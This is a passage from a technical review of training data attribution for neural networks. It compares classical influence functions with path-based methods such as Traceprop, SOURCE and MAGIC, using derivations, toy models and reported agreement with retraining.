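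In the larger experiment, which measured speed, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, on 1% of the Pile, a large collection of text. They compared their method with LoGRA, which computes influence functions at the final weights from projected gradients. On one A100 graphics processor, their method processed 668 examples per second against 42 for LoGRA, and both needed about 170 gigabytes of disk space. Much of the difference in speed arises because LoGRA has to recompute every gradient after training, whereas their method uses gradients logged during the run.

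According to the embeddings, batches from the very beginning of training had a large influence on the final model. Batches soon after that had much less influence, which then rose gradually towards the end. Wang and colleagues used this pattern to decide when to select training data carefully. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout.

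The selection experiment is useful evidence, but the influence curve is less certain because Wang and colleagues trained the models with AdamW, while the embeddings use the SGD formula. This mismatch lowered accuracy in tests by Deng and colleagues.

### Traceprop: logging during training

Data value embedding still needs a backward pass over the stored gradients. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) removes this pass too, by recording everything the scores need while the model trains. For a linear layer, an example's gradient is a sum of outer products between the layer's inputs and the derivatives of the loss with respect to its outputs. Training already computes both factors. Traceprop projects each factor to a few numbers and stores the resulting small matrix. With eight numbers per factor, it stores 64 numbers per layer for each example.

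Traceprop also collects the covariances of the projected factors, which give a rough estimate $C$ of the curvature. Apart from scale, the score is

$$\sum_{k:\,j\in S_k}\big\langle\nabla f(w_N),\,C^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_j(w_k)\big\rangle$$

with projected gradients in each layer. The one matrix $C^{-1}$ takes the place of all the propagators. It reduces the weight of directions with high curvature, but it treats early and late steps alike. In the two-step calculation, any fixed multiplier gives A twice the score of B, although their true influences are equal. Traceprop therefore has gradients from the whole path but makes no use of their order.

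Nautiyal measured the extra training time on an A100 while fine-tuning Pythia-1B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full model. Traceprop added 2.6% to the training time, compared with 10.7% for the fastest setting of LogIX, the software that implements LoGRA. For Pythia-6.9B, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. Nautiyal did not find out why both methods slowed training more on the larger model.

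Measuring the LDS requires hundreds of retrainings, so Nautiyal measured it on a small transformer trained from scratch. Traceprop had an LDS of 0.641 and LogIX had 0.639, a difference well within the noise. Without the curvature correction, Traceprop's LDS fell to 0.586. In a single comparison, gradients recorded along the training path were about as accurate as gradients computed at the end of training.

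The test was uninformative on a pretrained model. After fine-tuning Pythia-160M to classify the sentiment of film reviews, Nautiyal found an LDS of 0.070 for Traceprop and 0.065 for LogIX. The estimated maximum LDS was only 0.167, with an uncertainty about twice that size. A pretrained model depends little on any one fine-tuning example, so there was almost no effect to predict. The evidence that Traceprop's scores are accurate therefore comes only from a very small model, even though the method ran fast on models with billions of weights.

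## Influence functions at the final weights compared with solves along the path

People who download a published model get its final weights but usually no record of the training run. The classical influence function needs only those weights and the training data. Cook and Weisberg described it for regression in a 1982 book, and Koh and Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017.

### From a zero gradient to an inverse Hessian

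The derivation assumes that training always finds the minimum of the loss. Let $w^*(\lambda)$ be the minimum when the dial on example $j$ stands at $\lambda$. The gradient of the reweighted loss is zero there:

$$\nabla L_S(w^*(\lambda)) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\nabla\ell_j(w^*(\lambda)) = 0$$

This holds for every $\lambda$, so we can differentiate it. At $\lambda = 0$ we get

$$H\,\frac{dw^*}{d\lambda} = \frac1n\nabla\ell_j(w^*), \qquad \text{influence of } j \text{ on } f = \frac1n\,\nabla f(w^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_j(w^*)$$

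The path doesn't appear. To find the connection, we return to the forward sensitivity equation and suppose that $H$ is constant with positive eigenvalues. If the gradient on example $j$ is constant too, the solution is

$$v(T) = \frac1n\int_0^T e^{-Hs}\,ds\;\nabla\ell_j = \frac1n\,H^{-1}\big(\text{identity} - e^{-HT}\big)\,\nabla\ell_j$$

As $T$ grows, the exponential vanishes and leaves the classical formula.

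In a real run the gradient changes even if the curvature doesn't, because the weights are still moving towards the minimum. This makes no difference in the limit, since later training erases the effects of early pushes, but it can matter a lot in a finite run. The two-weight model has constant curvature. The table shows the first example's influence on its test output:

| Length of run $T$ | Along the path | Classical, at final weights | Actual change on removal |
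|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.424 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.325 |
| 20 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 0.490 |

In the shortest run, the classical value is seven times the path value. In the longest run, it is about a fifth of the path value, because the classical formula uses only the small gradient that remains at the end, while the path solve includes the larger gradients from earlier in training. Both values tend to zero, so their difference does too and the limit holds, but their ratio does not converge to 1.

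### A finite run acts like damping

The constant-gradient solution has the same form as one segment of SOURCE. Along a direction with curvature $\kappa$, it multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\kappa T})/\kappa$, which is close to $1/\kappa$ for large $\kappa$ and to $T$ for small $\kappa$.

People who compute influence functions often add a constant $\mu$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian so that they can invert it. This damping gives a multiplier of $1/(\kappa+\mu)$. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* points out that the damped multiplier behaves like the path multiplier if $\mu = 1/T$, or $1/(\eta K)$ for $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$. With this choice, when no curvature is negative, the path multiplier is at least as large as the damped one and at most 30% larger. For example, 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 correspond to $\mu = 0.001$. Researchers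 usually choose the damping by hand, and this comparison gives them a reason to prefer a particular value.

The usual ways of computing $H^{-1}v$ have a similar connection to the path. One of the two iterative methods that Koh and Liang used, LiSSA, starts from $q = 0$ and repeats

$$q \leftarrow v + (\text{identity} - \eta H)\,q$$

After $K$ rounds of LiSSA, $\eta q$ equals $\big(\text{identity} - (\text{identity}-\eta H)^K\big)H^{-1}v$. Summing a backward solve over $K$ steps, with the Hessian frozen at its final value, gives the same vector. Stopping LiSSA early leaves the same shortfall in low-curvature directions as a short training run.

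The comparison with damping fails for negative curvature. At $\kappa = -2/T$, the path multiplier is $3.2\,T$ because training amplifies the push, but the damped Hessian gives a multiplier of $-T$, which has the wrong sign.

### Stopping before the gradient reaches zero

In practice, the gradient at the final weights is rarely zero. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues note in *Under the Influence* (2026) that people seldom train neural networks to convergence, and that the loss often has flat or negatively curved directions where training stops.

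The formula can fail badly, as it does for the one-weight model from the section on transfer operators. The model's Hessian is $3u-1$, where $u$ is the output, and the classical response of the output to a small label change is $2u/(3u-1)$. The table also gives the result of replacing the Hessian with its Gauss–Newton part, damped by $1/T$.

| Length of run $T$ | True response | Classical | Damped Gauss–Newton |
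|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.212 | −1.53 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 0.671 | 2.56 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 1.209 | 1.090 | 0.774 |
| 5 | 1.003 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

The classical formula gives the wrong sign until about $T = 0.75$, when the output passes one third and the formula divides by zero. By $T = 5$ the model has nearly converged and the formula is accurate.

The Gauss–Newton matrix $J_S^{\top}BJ_S$ has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs, so with damping it is always invertible. It gives a much better answer than the plain Hessian in the short runs but a worse one in the longer runs, because the damping still reduces the response when training has almost finished.

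Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, defend the use of influence functions on unconverged networks. If we remove an example and continue training from the final weights, much of the change comes from the extra training. They call that part of the change a nuisance and argue that an influence score is better without it. This is a fair objection to using continued training as the standard of comparison, but it doesn't apply to a path solve, which compares two runs of the same length.

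### More than one optimum

A network with more weights than training outputs usually has many sets of weights that minimise the loss, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. In the two-weight model, removing the first example leaves a line of minima, $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. If we retrain from zero, we reach $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and a test output of $\tfrac12$. If we start from the fully trained weights $(1,0)$, they already fit the remaining example perfectly, so training doesn't change them and the test output stays at 0.

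Bae and colleagues call this difference the warm-start gap. The classical formula is a derivative at the final weights, so at best it can describe retraining from those weights. For the fully trained model it gives zero, which is correct for a warm start but wrong by a half for a cold start.

The path derivative doesn't close the gap here, since it also tends to zero as training continues.

### Directions with no curvature

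With many minima come directions in which the loss is flat, and there the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves a version of the long-time limit that allows for this. If SGD settles at a local minimum, the derivative along the run approaches

$$\frac1n\,H^{+}\nabla\ell_j + (\text{a vector in the null space of } H)$$

where the pseudoinverse $H^+$ inverts the curvature where it is nonzero and gives zero elsewhere. The null-space vector depends on the history of the run and may never settle. If the run ends at a saddle point instead, we should expect the derivative to diverge.

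The theorem doesn't need a convex loss or a unique optimum, so it is a much better foundation than the original derivation. It requires the learning rates to fall towards zero while their sum grows without limit. The gradient on example $j$ must also have no component in the flat directions at any local minimum. Otherwise, the example would keep moving the weights along a flat direction, with no opposing gradient to bring them back, and the derivative would grow for as long as training continued.

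In a test on the UCI Concrete dataset, the correlation between the path and classical predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training. The gradient of the test output had almost no component in the null space, so the missing vector had little effect. This is encouraging, but the regression problem was small, and correlation doesn't measure errors of scale like those in the two-weight table. A real run also has a finite total learning rate $T$, so in directions where the curvature is much smaller than $1/T$, the derivative is still far from its limit when training stops.

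The same paper's second justification treats the final weights as a random draw from a distribution with density proportional to $e^{-\beta L_S(w)}$, which strongly favours low losses when $\beta$ is large. In the limit of large $\beta$, shifting every draw by the classical influence function gives the best match, among smooth shifts, to the distribution for a slightly reweighted loss. The proof assumes that the loss on example $j$ is the same at every global minimum. A network that can fit all its data exactly meets this condition, but under squared loss the gradient on the example is then zero, which makes the predicted shift zero.

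### The order of the data

The classical formula gives an example the same score whether training used it at the beginning or the end. This is defensible when we shuffle the data and reuse it over many epochs. Anyone who retrained would probably shuffle again, so an example's average effect over different orders is more useful than its effect in one order.

Shuffling does not help when training has distinct stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. For example, we can train a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$ in two stages. The first stage runs to convergence on two examples with labels 1 and 3, which brings the weight to 2. The second runs for three units of time on one example with label 0, and the weight falls to 0.10. Without the label-3 example, the weight would have been 1 after the first stage and 0.05 after the second, so removing that example lowers the final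 weight by 0.05.

The classical formula, applied to all three examples together, predicts a fall of 0.97. It treats the final weight as the optimum for the combined data, but the second stage has erased most of the first stage's effect. A path solve carries that effect through the second stage and shrinks it by the right factor. SOURCE can do the same with one segment for each stage.

### A different question with an exact answer

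Bae and colleagues respond to these failures by changing what the formula is supposed to estimate. They construct an objective for which the final weights are already optimal, wherever training stopped. Let $\phi_i$ be the loss on example $i$ as a function of the network's output $u_i$, and let $u_i^s$ be the output at the final weights $w^s$. They replace each loss with its Bregman divergence from the current output:

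$$D_i(w) = \phi_i(u_i) - \phi_i(u_i^s) - \nabla\phi_i(u_i^s)^{\top}(u_i - u_i^s)$$

For squared loss this is half the squared distance between the new output and the current one. It is as if we had replaced the labels with the network's own predictions. The weights then minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_i D_i(w) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\,\ell_j(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|w-w^s\|^2$$

The solution as a function of $\lambda$ is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the weights would move if we raised the loss on example $j$ while keeping the outputs and the weights close to their present values. At $\lambda = 0$ its derivative is

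$$\frac1n\big(J_S^{\top}BJ_S + \mu\,\text{identity}\big)^{-1}\nabla\ell_j(w^s)$$

The residual curvature is zero because the divergences have zero slope at the current outputs. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the damped Gauss–Newton formula is therefore exact for this object, even without convergence.

To find out why influence functions disagree with retraining, Bae and colleagues split the difference into five parts. Three arise because influence functions approximate something other than retraining. These parts come from starting at the final weights, the effect of the damping term, and stopping before convergence. The other two are numerical errors from using a derivative and from solving the linear system approximately. The first three made up most of the difference in every neural network they tested. More damping reduced the numerical errors but moved the result further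 from that of retraining.

Influence estimates for five image classifiers trained on MNIST were tested by removing 20 random examples, one at a time. The estimates' rank correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.99 with the PBRF and from −0.08 to 0.12 with retraining from scratch. However, noise between retraining runs could hide a good prediction when only one example is removed.

The high correlations show that the derivative closely follows the function it comes from, but not that this function describes the role an example played in training. At $\lambda = 1$, the divergence for example $j$ combines with $-\ell_j$ and leaves only a term proportional to the slope of the loss on that example. If the network fits the example exactly, the slope is zero and the PBRF predicts no change, however important the example was earlier in training. This happens for the first example in the fully trained two-weight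 model.

The local answer may still be enough for some purposes. Bae and colleagues argue that it can help find mislabelled examples, which tend to keep a large loss. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high influence scores identify relevant text. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. After checking that the model had learned the construction or fact from those sentences, they looked for the sentences among the highest-scoring examples. The top examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact itself.

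### Factored curvature and large models

The classical formula has a large practical advantage, because it involves only one curvature matrix and we can approximate that matrix compactly. In a layer that multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix, an example's gradient is the outer product of $a$ with $s$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats $a$ and $s$ as independent, which gives

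$$\text{curvature of the layer} \approx A\otimes S, \qquad A = \text{average of } aa^{\top}, \quad S = \text{average of } ss^{\top}$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ have about 17 million each. To apply the damped inverse, we write the gradient as a matrix, rotate it into the eigenbases of $A$ and $S$, divide each entry by $\mu$ plus the corresponding product of eigenvalues, and rotate back. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but replaces the products of eigenvalues with curvatures measured along each direction.

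The average uses labels drawn from the model's predictions. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that this gives the Gauss–Newton matrix for a cross-entropy loss. Sampling labels this way avoids the error that the true labels cause in data value embeddings. If a model gives one of two classes the probability $p$, the average over sampled labels is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, which is the correct curvature.

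*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the damped Gauss–Newton matrix with EK-FAC on language models of up to 52 billion weights. Later work has improved accuracy and reduced storage. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver, which gives a more accurate answer than EK-FAC alone. The 2026 method with one-bit projections divides each gradient by the square root of the curvature and stores only the signs of the resulting numbers. An inner product between a stored training gradient and a new query gradient then approximates the influence.

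These methods still treat each layer separately, and some leave layers out. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) computes curvature only for selected feed-forward layers, so it treats all other weights as fixed.

### What each approach needs

| | Classical formula | Exact path solve | SOURCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | one checkpoint | every step, or checkpoints and a replay | six checkpoints in its main tests |
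| Work per prediction | one inverse-curvature product, one pass over the data | one backward solve through the run | a few curvature products, one pass per checkpoint |
| Record of the run | none | batches, learning rates, random choices | learning rates and step counts |
| Optimiser | ignored | must match the run | can be included |
| Several training stages | no | yes | yes |
| Large models treated | 52 billion weights | 300,000 weights for exact solves by 2024; later 2 billion over 150 steps | 120 million weights |

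The two-billion-weight case is the data-selection experiment of Engstrom and colleagues, which trained only a small set of added weights. Deng and colleagues applied a path method with approximate curvature to a language model with about a billion weights.

For a single prediction, the difference in computation is smaller than it may appear from the table, because the classical method still needs an inner product with the gradient of every training example. A backward solve through the run takes several times as much work as this scan of the training set for a language model that saw each text once, and several hundred times as much for an image classifier trained for 100 epochs.

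The classical method has a bigger advantage when there are many predictions to explain. All the training gradients come from the same checkpoint, so we can compress and store them once and reuse them for every query. We have to rerun an exact backward solve for each query. Sindlinger and colleagues left SOURCE and MAGIC out of their comparison for this reason, although they expected both to estimate the effect of removing an example more accurately.

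### Does the path form generalise influence functions?

We can also use the classical formula to test Litman and Guo's claim that the transfer operator $G$ generalises influence functions and stays exact when the kernel changes.

For an infinitesimal reweighting, their Theorem G.10 gives the exact derivative of gradient flow. If the Hessian at a minimum is positive definite, that derivative approaches the classical formula with enough training.

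But the theorem is about the influence solve, while the claim in the paper's main text is about the transfer operator $G$. All the classical assumptions hold in the fully trained one-weight model. When the output is $w$, the classical response $w/H$ matches the true value of 0.707, while $G$ gave 1.074. $G$ therefore disagrees with the classical formula in a case where the formula is correct, which a generalisation should not do.

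In general, neither $G$ nor the path derivative from a single run gives the exact effect of deleting an example and retraining. But in linear regression, the final fit is enough to compute this effect exactly, using the leverage formula that earlier tested the generalisation estimate.

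## How well the computed influences match retraining

To find out whether a computed influence is right, we can remove some of the data, train again and compare. Even an exact derivative can fail this test. Removal is a finite change, so a derivative can be far off when the response is curved, as it was for the high-leverage examples in least squares. The response can also be rough. Suppose the output $f$ depends on the dial $\lambda$ for one example as

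$$q(\lambda) = 0.1\,\lambda + 0.001\,\sin(1000\,\lambda)$$

Removing the example changes $f$ by 0.101, but the derivative at $\lambda = 0$ is 1.1, about eleven times too large. The ripple never moves $f$ by more than 0.001, yet it accounts for nearly all of that derivative. Retraining with a new random seed also gives a different model, even with no data removed.

### MAGIC: repeating one run with some data missing

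Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, deal with the seeds by fixing them. Let $\hat f$ be a prediction of the output after retraining on some subset. Averaged over seeds, its squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}f\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A method that uses only the data can do nothing about the second part. Ilyas and Engstrom make it zero by fixing the starting weights and the batch order, which they call the single-model setting. When they remove an example, the batches that contained it keep their places in the order and simply lack that example. The retrained model is therefore the one this particular run would have produced without the example.

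MAGIC computes the discrete adjoint of this run, using REPLAY to recover the optimiser states. It then predicts the effect of removing a subset of examples by adding up their derivatives.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method on three models against TRAK, which linearises the network around its final weights, and EK-FAC influence functions. The table shows the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for random removals of 1% of the data.

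| Model | Training data | Test inputs | MAGIC | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 50 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 4,608 passages from Wikitext | 50 | close to 1 | below 0.4 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA | about 300,000 instruction examples | 32 | 0.97 | no better than chance |

MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly, while the baselines' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude. The test favours MAGIC, because the baselines are not given the order of the batches in the run being repeated. Some of their error arises because they estimate effects on the average run instead of on that particular run.

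The LDS fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. They attribute this to curvature and describe MAGIC as "in some sense optimal among linear predictors", which is true only close to the full dataset. Suppose that removing example $i$ alone changes $f$ by $a_i$, and that removing $i$ and $j$ together changes it by $a_i + a_j + b_{ij}$. If a random 20% of the other examples are already missing, removing $i$ changes $f$ by $a_i + 0.2\sum_j b_{ij}$ on average. A linear predictor with these coefficients would do better on 20% removals than one built from the derivative at the full dataset.

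For each prediction, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so the 50 CIFAR-10 test images take as much as 150 to 250 training runs. A single retraining gives the exact effect of one removal on every test input, so retraining is better for studying a particular removal. MAGIC is useful for comparing many possible removals when only a few predictions matter. For many predictions, Chen and colleagues treat each prediction's derivatives as a row of one influence matrix and aim to recover the whole matrix.

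MAGIC also requires that training respond smoothly to changes in the data weights, so Ilyas and Engstrom used the extra constant inside Adam's square root for the language models. Where smoothing is difficult, they suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then omit any effect the data had during those first steps.

### Longer runs

The CIFAR-10 run took only 600 steps. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to a run of 30,518 steps. They trained a language model with 86 million weights from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic, then tried to find which 512-token blocks of training data affected its loss on problems that require adding and then multiplying. The model had seen only the reverse order in training.

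The backward vector grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.5%, a number that starts at 1 takes about 17,800 steps to exceed the largest single-precision value. The scores for the first 42% of the run should then overflow, and 44.7% of scores did. The largest finite score was $5.5\times10^{30}$. Even if that is the correct derivative, it is useless for predicting the effect of a removal.

Lee and colleagues repeated the calculation, clipping the backward vector whenever it grew too large. Clipping removed the overflow, but the LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each seed had 12 retrained subsets, so neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Clipping at one step also shrinks the scores of all earlier steps relative to later ones, so the clipped scores are no longer derivatives of the run.

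The computed influences matched retraining much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took a checkpoint, trained for 100 more steps on new data, and attributed only those steps. They did this at four points in the training of a model with 152 million weights, retraining 48 times at each point, each time with a different 1% of the blocks removed. The median LDS was 0.99 at three of the points and 0.86 at the fourth, where the model was just starting to solve the arithmetic problems.

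For the smaller model, accuracy fell quickly as the window grew. These results are for batches of 256 blocks:

| Steps in window | LDS |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.28 |
| 400 | −0.08 |

Batch size seemed to matter too, since the LDS was just 0.08 for batches of 64 blocks. But smaller batches also meant more steps for the same data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps.

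As a baseline, Lee and colleagues scored each block by the inner product of its gradient with the test gradient at the start of the window. These scores had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21 on the same retrained subsets, so following the updates clearly helps even over a short window. But a window's scores only describe how its data affects the model at the end of that window, and later training may strengthen or erase that effect.

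### Where the errors come from

Deng and colleagues sort the errors of path-based methods into three classes. Config-level errors arise when the formula doesn't match the training procedure, such as when we apply the SGD recursion to a run that used AdamW. Algorithm-level errors come from approximations, such as using a derivative in place of a finite removal. System-level errors come from rounding and from hardware that doesn't repeat a calculation exactly.

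For a small network trained on MNIST with AdamW, the SGD recursion's error was split by source at each point in the run. The share due to assuming SGD instead of AdamW grew towards the end of training and was larger at lower learning rates. Nearly all of the rest came from the estimated change in the weights, and system-level error was small. The growth towards the end makes sense because a removal there leaves little time for approximation errors to build up, while the wrong update rule causes error immediately.

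Matching the recursion to the optimiser improved the rank correlation with the true effects in all the AdamW runs described earlier. Deng and colleagues also trained the small network with SGD. At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the SGD recursion had a correlation of 0.707 and the AdamW recursion 0.047. So neither recursion is better in general, and the gain comes from using the one that matches the optimiser.

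They attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order approximation, but some of their results suggest another cause. For a small convolutional network trained with SGD, the influences computed with the SGD recursion had a correlation of 0.81 with retraining at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, but only about 0.6 at three lower rates, down to $10^{-6}$. First-order error should almost vanish at low rates, and the correlation for the fully connected network did rise to 0.97. The calculation for the convolutional network used only a random subset of the weights, which probably explains the difference.

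Without retraining, we can still estimate which examples have the largest first-order errors. If $v$ is the predicted change in the weights after removing an example, the error added to weight $i$ at step $t$ is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\|v\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat\nu_i}} + \frac{(H_t v)_i^2}{\hat\nu_i}\right)$$

where $\hat\nu$ is Adam's average of squared gradients. The first term comes from third derivatives of the loss and the second from Adam's square root. Both grow with the square of $v$, whereas the influence grows in proportion to $v$, so the examples with the largest predicted effects tend to have the least reliable predictions. Deng and colleagues summed this estimate over the steps and compared it with the actual error in the weights. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.89.

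### The case for looking only a few steps ahead

Because errors build up, Deng and colleagues recommend short horizons for choosing training data. At each step, they score a batch of candidates by their predicted effect on the validation loss $K$ steps later, and train on the best ones. A larger $K$ includes more of an example's later effects, but adds more error. On MNIST, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. Since 25 was the longest horizon tested, the best value at the lowest rate could be higher.

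They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on half of the candidate data. Test perplexity was 1.89 when they chose the data with $K=2$ and 1.96 when they used influences from a complete earlier run (lower is better). This is encouraging for short horizons, but the two methods differ in more than their horizon. The short-horizon method scores examples with the current weights, while the other uses scores from a run on different data, which become outdated as soon as the selection changes the training path.

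Measuring influence over a short horizon can even give it the wrong sign. In a simulated lunar-landing task, Liu and colleagues found experiences that looked harmful within the current round of training but improved the policy in the long run. They measured these influences by removing each experience from the run, so approximation error in an influence formula doesn't explain the reversal.

### This model or the average model

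MAGIC's success depends on measuring influence for a single training run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* argues for instead considering the distribution of outputs that training can produce over random seeds. An example's influence is then some measure of how this distribution changes when we remove the example. It could be the change in the mean or variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far we would have to move the old outputs to turn them into the new ones.

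A small case shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose there are only two possible seeds, equally likely, and the output is 10 with either. We remove each of three examples in turn:

| Example removed | Change, seed 1 | Change, seed 2 | Mean change | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| B | +2 | 0 | +1 | 1.4 |
| C | +1 | +3 | +2 | 2.2 |

A method that gives the exact changes for seed 1 ranks the examples A, B, C. The correct order for the mean over seeds is C, B, A, so the method's rank correlation with the mean is −1. A method that gives the exact means has a rank correlation of 1 with the mean and −1 with seed 1. The Wasserstein distance gives a third order, A, C, B. A ranks first because removing it changes the distribution most, making the output unpredictable even though the mean stays at 10.

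The same thing happened in a simple regression experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Removing one training example changed the mean prediction most, but removing a different one produced the largest Wasserstein distance. This second removal moved the mean only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. The usual LDS cannot detect the added uncertainty because it averages the retrained outputs over seeds, which leaves only the mean. The paper proposes versions of the LDS that use other measures.

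A path solve can estimate the distribution of outputs after retraining. We train with many seeds, compute the derivative along each run, and shift each output by its predicted change. On the UCI Concrete dataset, the shifted outputs were closer than the original outputs to those of retrained models, both in mean and in Wasserstein distance. This is a modest test, because the method only has to beat a prediction of no change.

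Ilyas and Engstrom consider predicting a single run harder than predicting the mean over seeds, because averaging a perfect single-run method over seeds predicts the mean perfectly, but individual runs can't be recovered from the mean. This is correct, but the averaging may take many runs. When Lee and colleagues compared scores for individual blocks across seeds, the rank correlations were between 0.00 and 0.08, even though the scores predicted retraining well within a run.

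We can make a rough estimate from these figures by supposing that each score is the block's average influence plus an independent part specific to the run. If scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.08, the run-specific part has 11.5 times the variance of the average influence. Exact scores from one run then have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.28$ with the average influence. To raise that to 0.9, we would have to average over about 49 runs, with a separate backward solve for each.

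*f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK, which take less compute, also give inconsistent scores across random seeds, and proposes comparing distributions instead. But variation alone doesn't show that a method is inaccurate, because an example's true effect can also differ from run to run.

Influence scores may be more stable across runs for groups of examples than for individual ones. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were overrepresented in run after run among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so we can't tell from the scores whether either group helps overall. To find out, Lee and colleagues removed whole groups. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after a random removal of the same size. Those examples also share the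 format of the test problems, so removing them may have taken away practice with the format as well as with the arithmetic.

The right target depends on the purpose. To investigate an odd output from a particular model, we need the influence in the run that produced that model. The average or spread across seeds is more useful for choosing data for a new model, since the next run will have a different seed.

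### What has been tested for transfer operators

The evidence so far is about influence solves. Litman and Guo report neither timings nor a comparison with retraining for the forward and backward solves that apply the transfer operators. Their numerical check of the coupling theorem compares predicted and actual displacements within one run.

Their other experiments test their one-step optimiser, which they compared with AdamW on three tasks:

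- **A differential equation with noisy initial data.** The network reached the target error in 2.4 times fewer iterations than with the best AdamW setting.
- **Division modulo 97.** A small transformer reached 95% accuracy on unseen problems after 5,950 steps instead of 29,450.
- **Fine-tuning on human preferences, with 30% of them reversed.** The accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct at telling preferred answers from rejected ones rose from 0.566 to 0.641.

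The optimiser performs well, but it never computes a propagator or a transfer operator over a longer window. Its results would be the same even if $G$ were useless for predicting how a network responds to changes in its data.

A direct test would change one training label, retrain with the same seed, and compare the new test outputs with the prediction from $G$. In the one-weight model, the transfer calculation underestimated the effect of a new label because it left out the change in the kernel. Running the test on a small network with about 100 images, few enough to store the matrices, would show how much this omission matters in practice.

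In *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, Amir (2026) later extended the theory, using the transfer operators to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it performs well on new data. Amir proves that this delay can be arbitrarily long even if the kernel never changes, because training fits some directions much more slowly than others.

A linear model with two weights can still have a large test error after training has removed almost all of its training loss. Suppose the training inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.1)$, with labels 1 and 0.1, and both weights start at zero. After 10 units of time, training has removed 99% of the loss, but the error on the test input $(0,1)$, whose correct output is 1, is still 0.95. It doesn't fall to 0.1 until about time 460. The second weight learns slowly because it has little effect on the training loss, but the test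 output depends only on that weight.

Amir also shows that test outputs can move a lot without reducing the test error, since they may move in the wrong direction. The same training run can generalise to one distribution of test inputs and fail on another. The paper includes a matrix-free protocol for experiments, but its announced results are theorems and constructed examples, so we can't judge from them how accurately the solves predict retraining.
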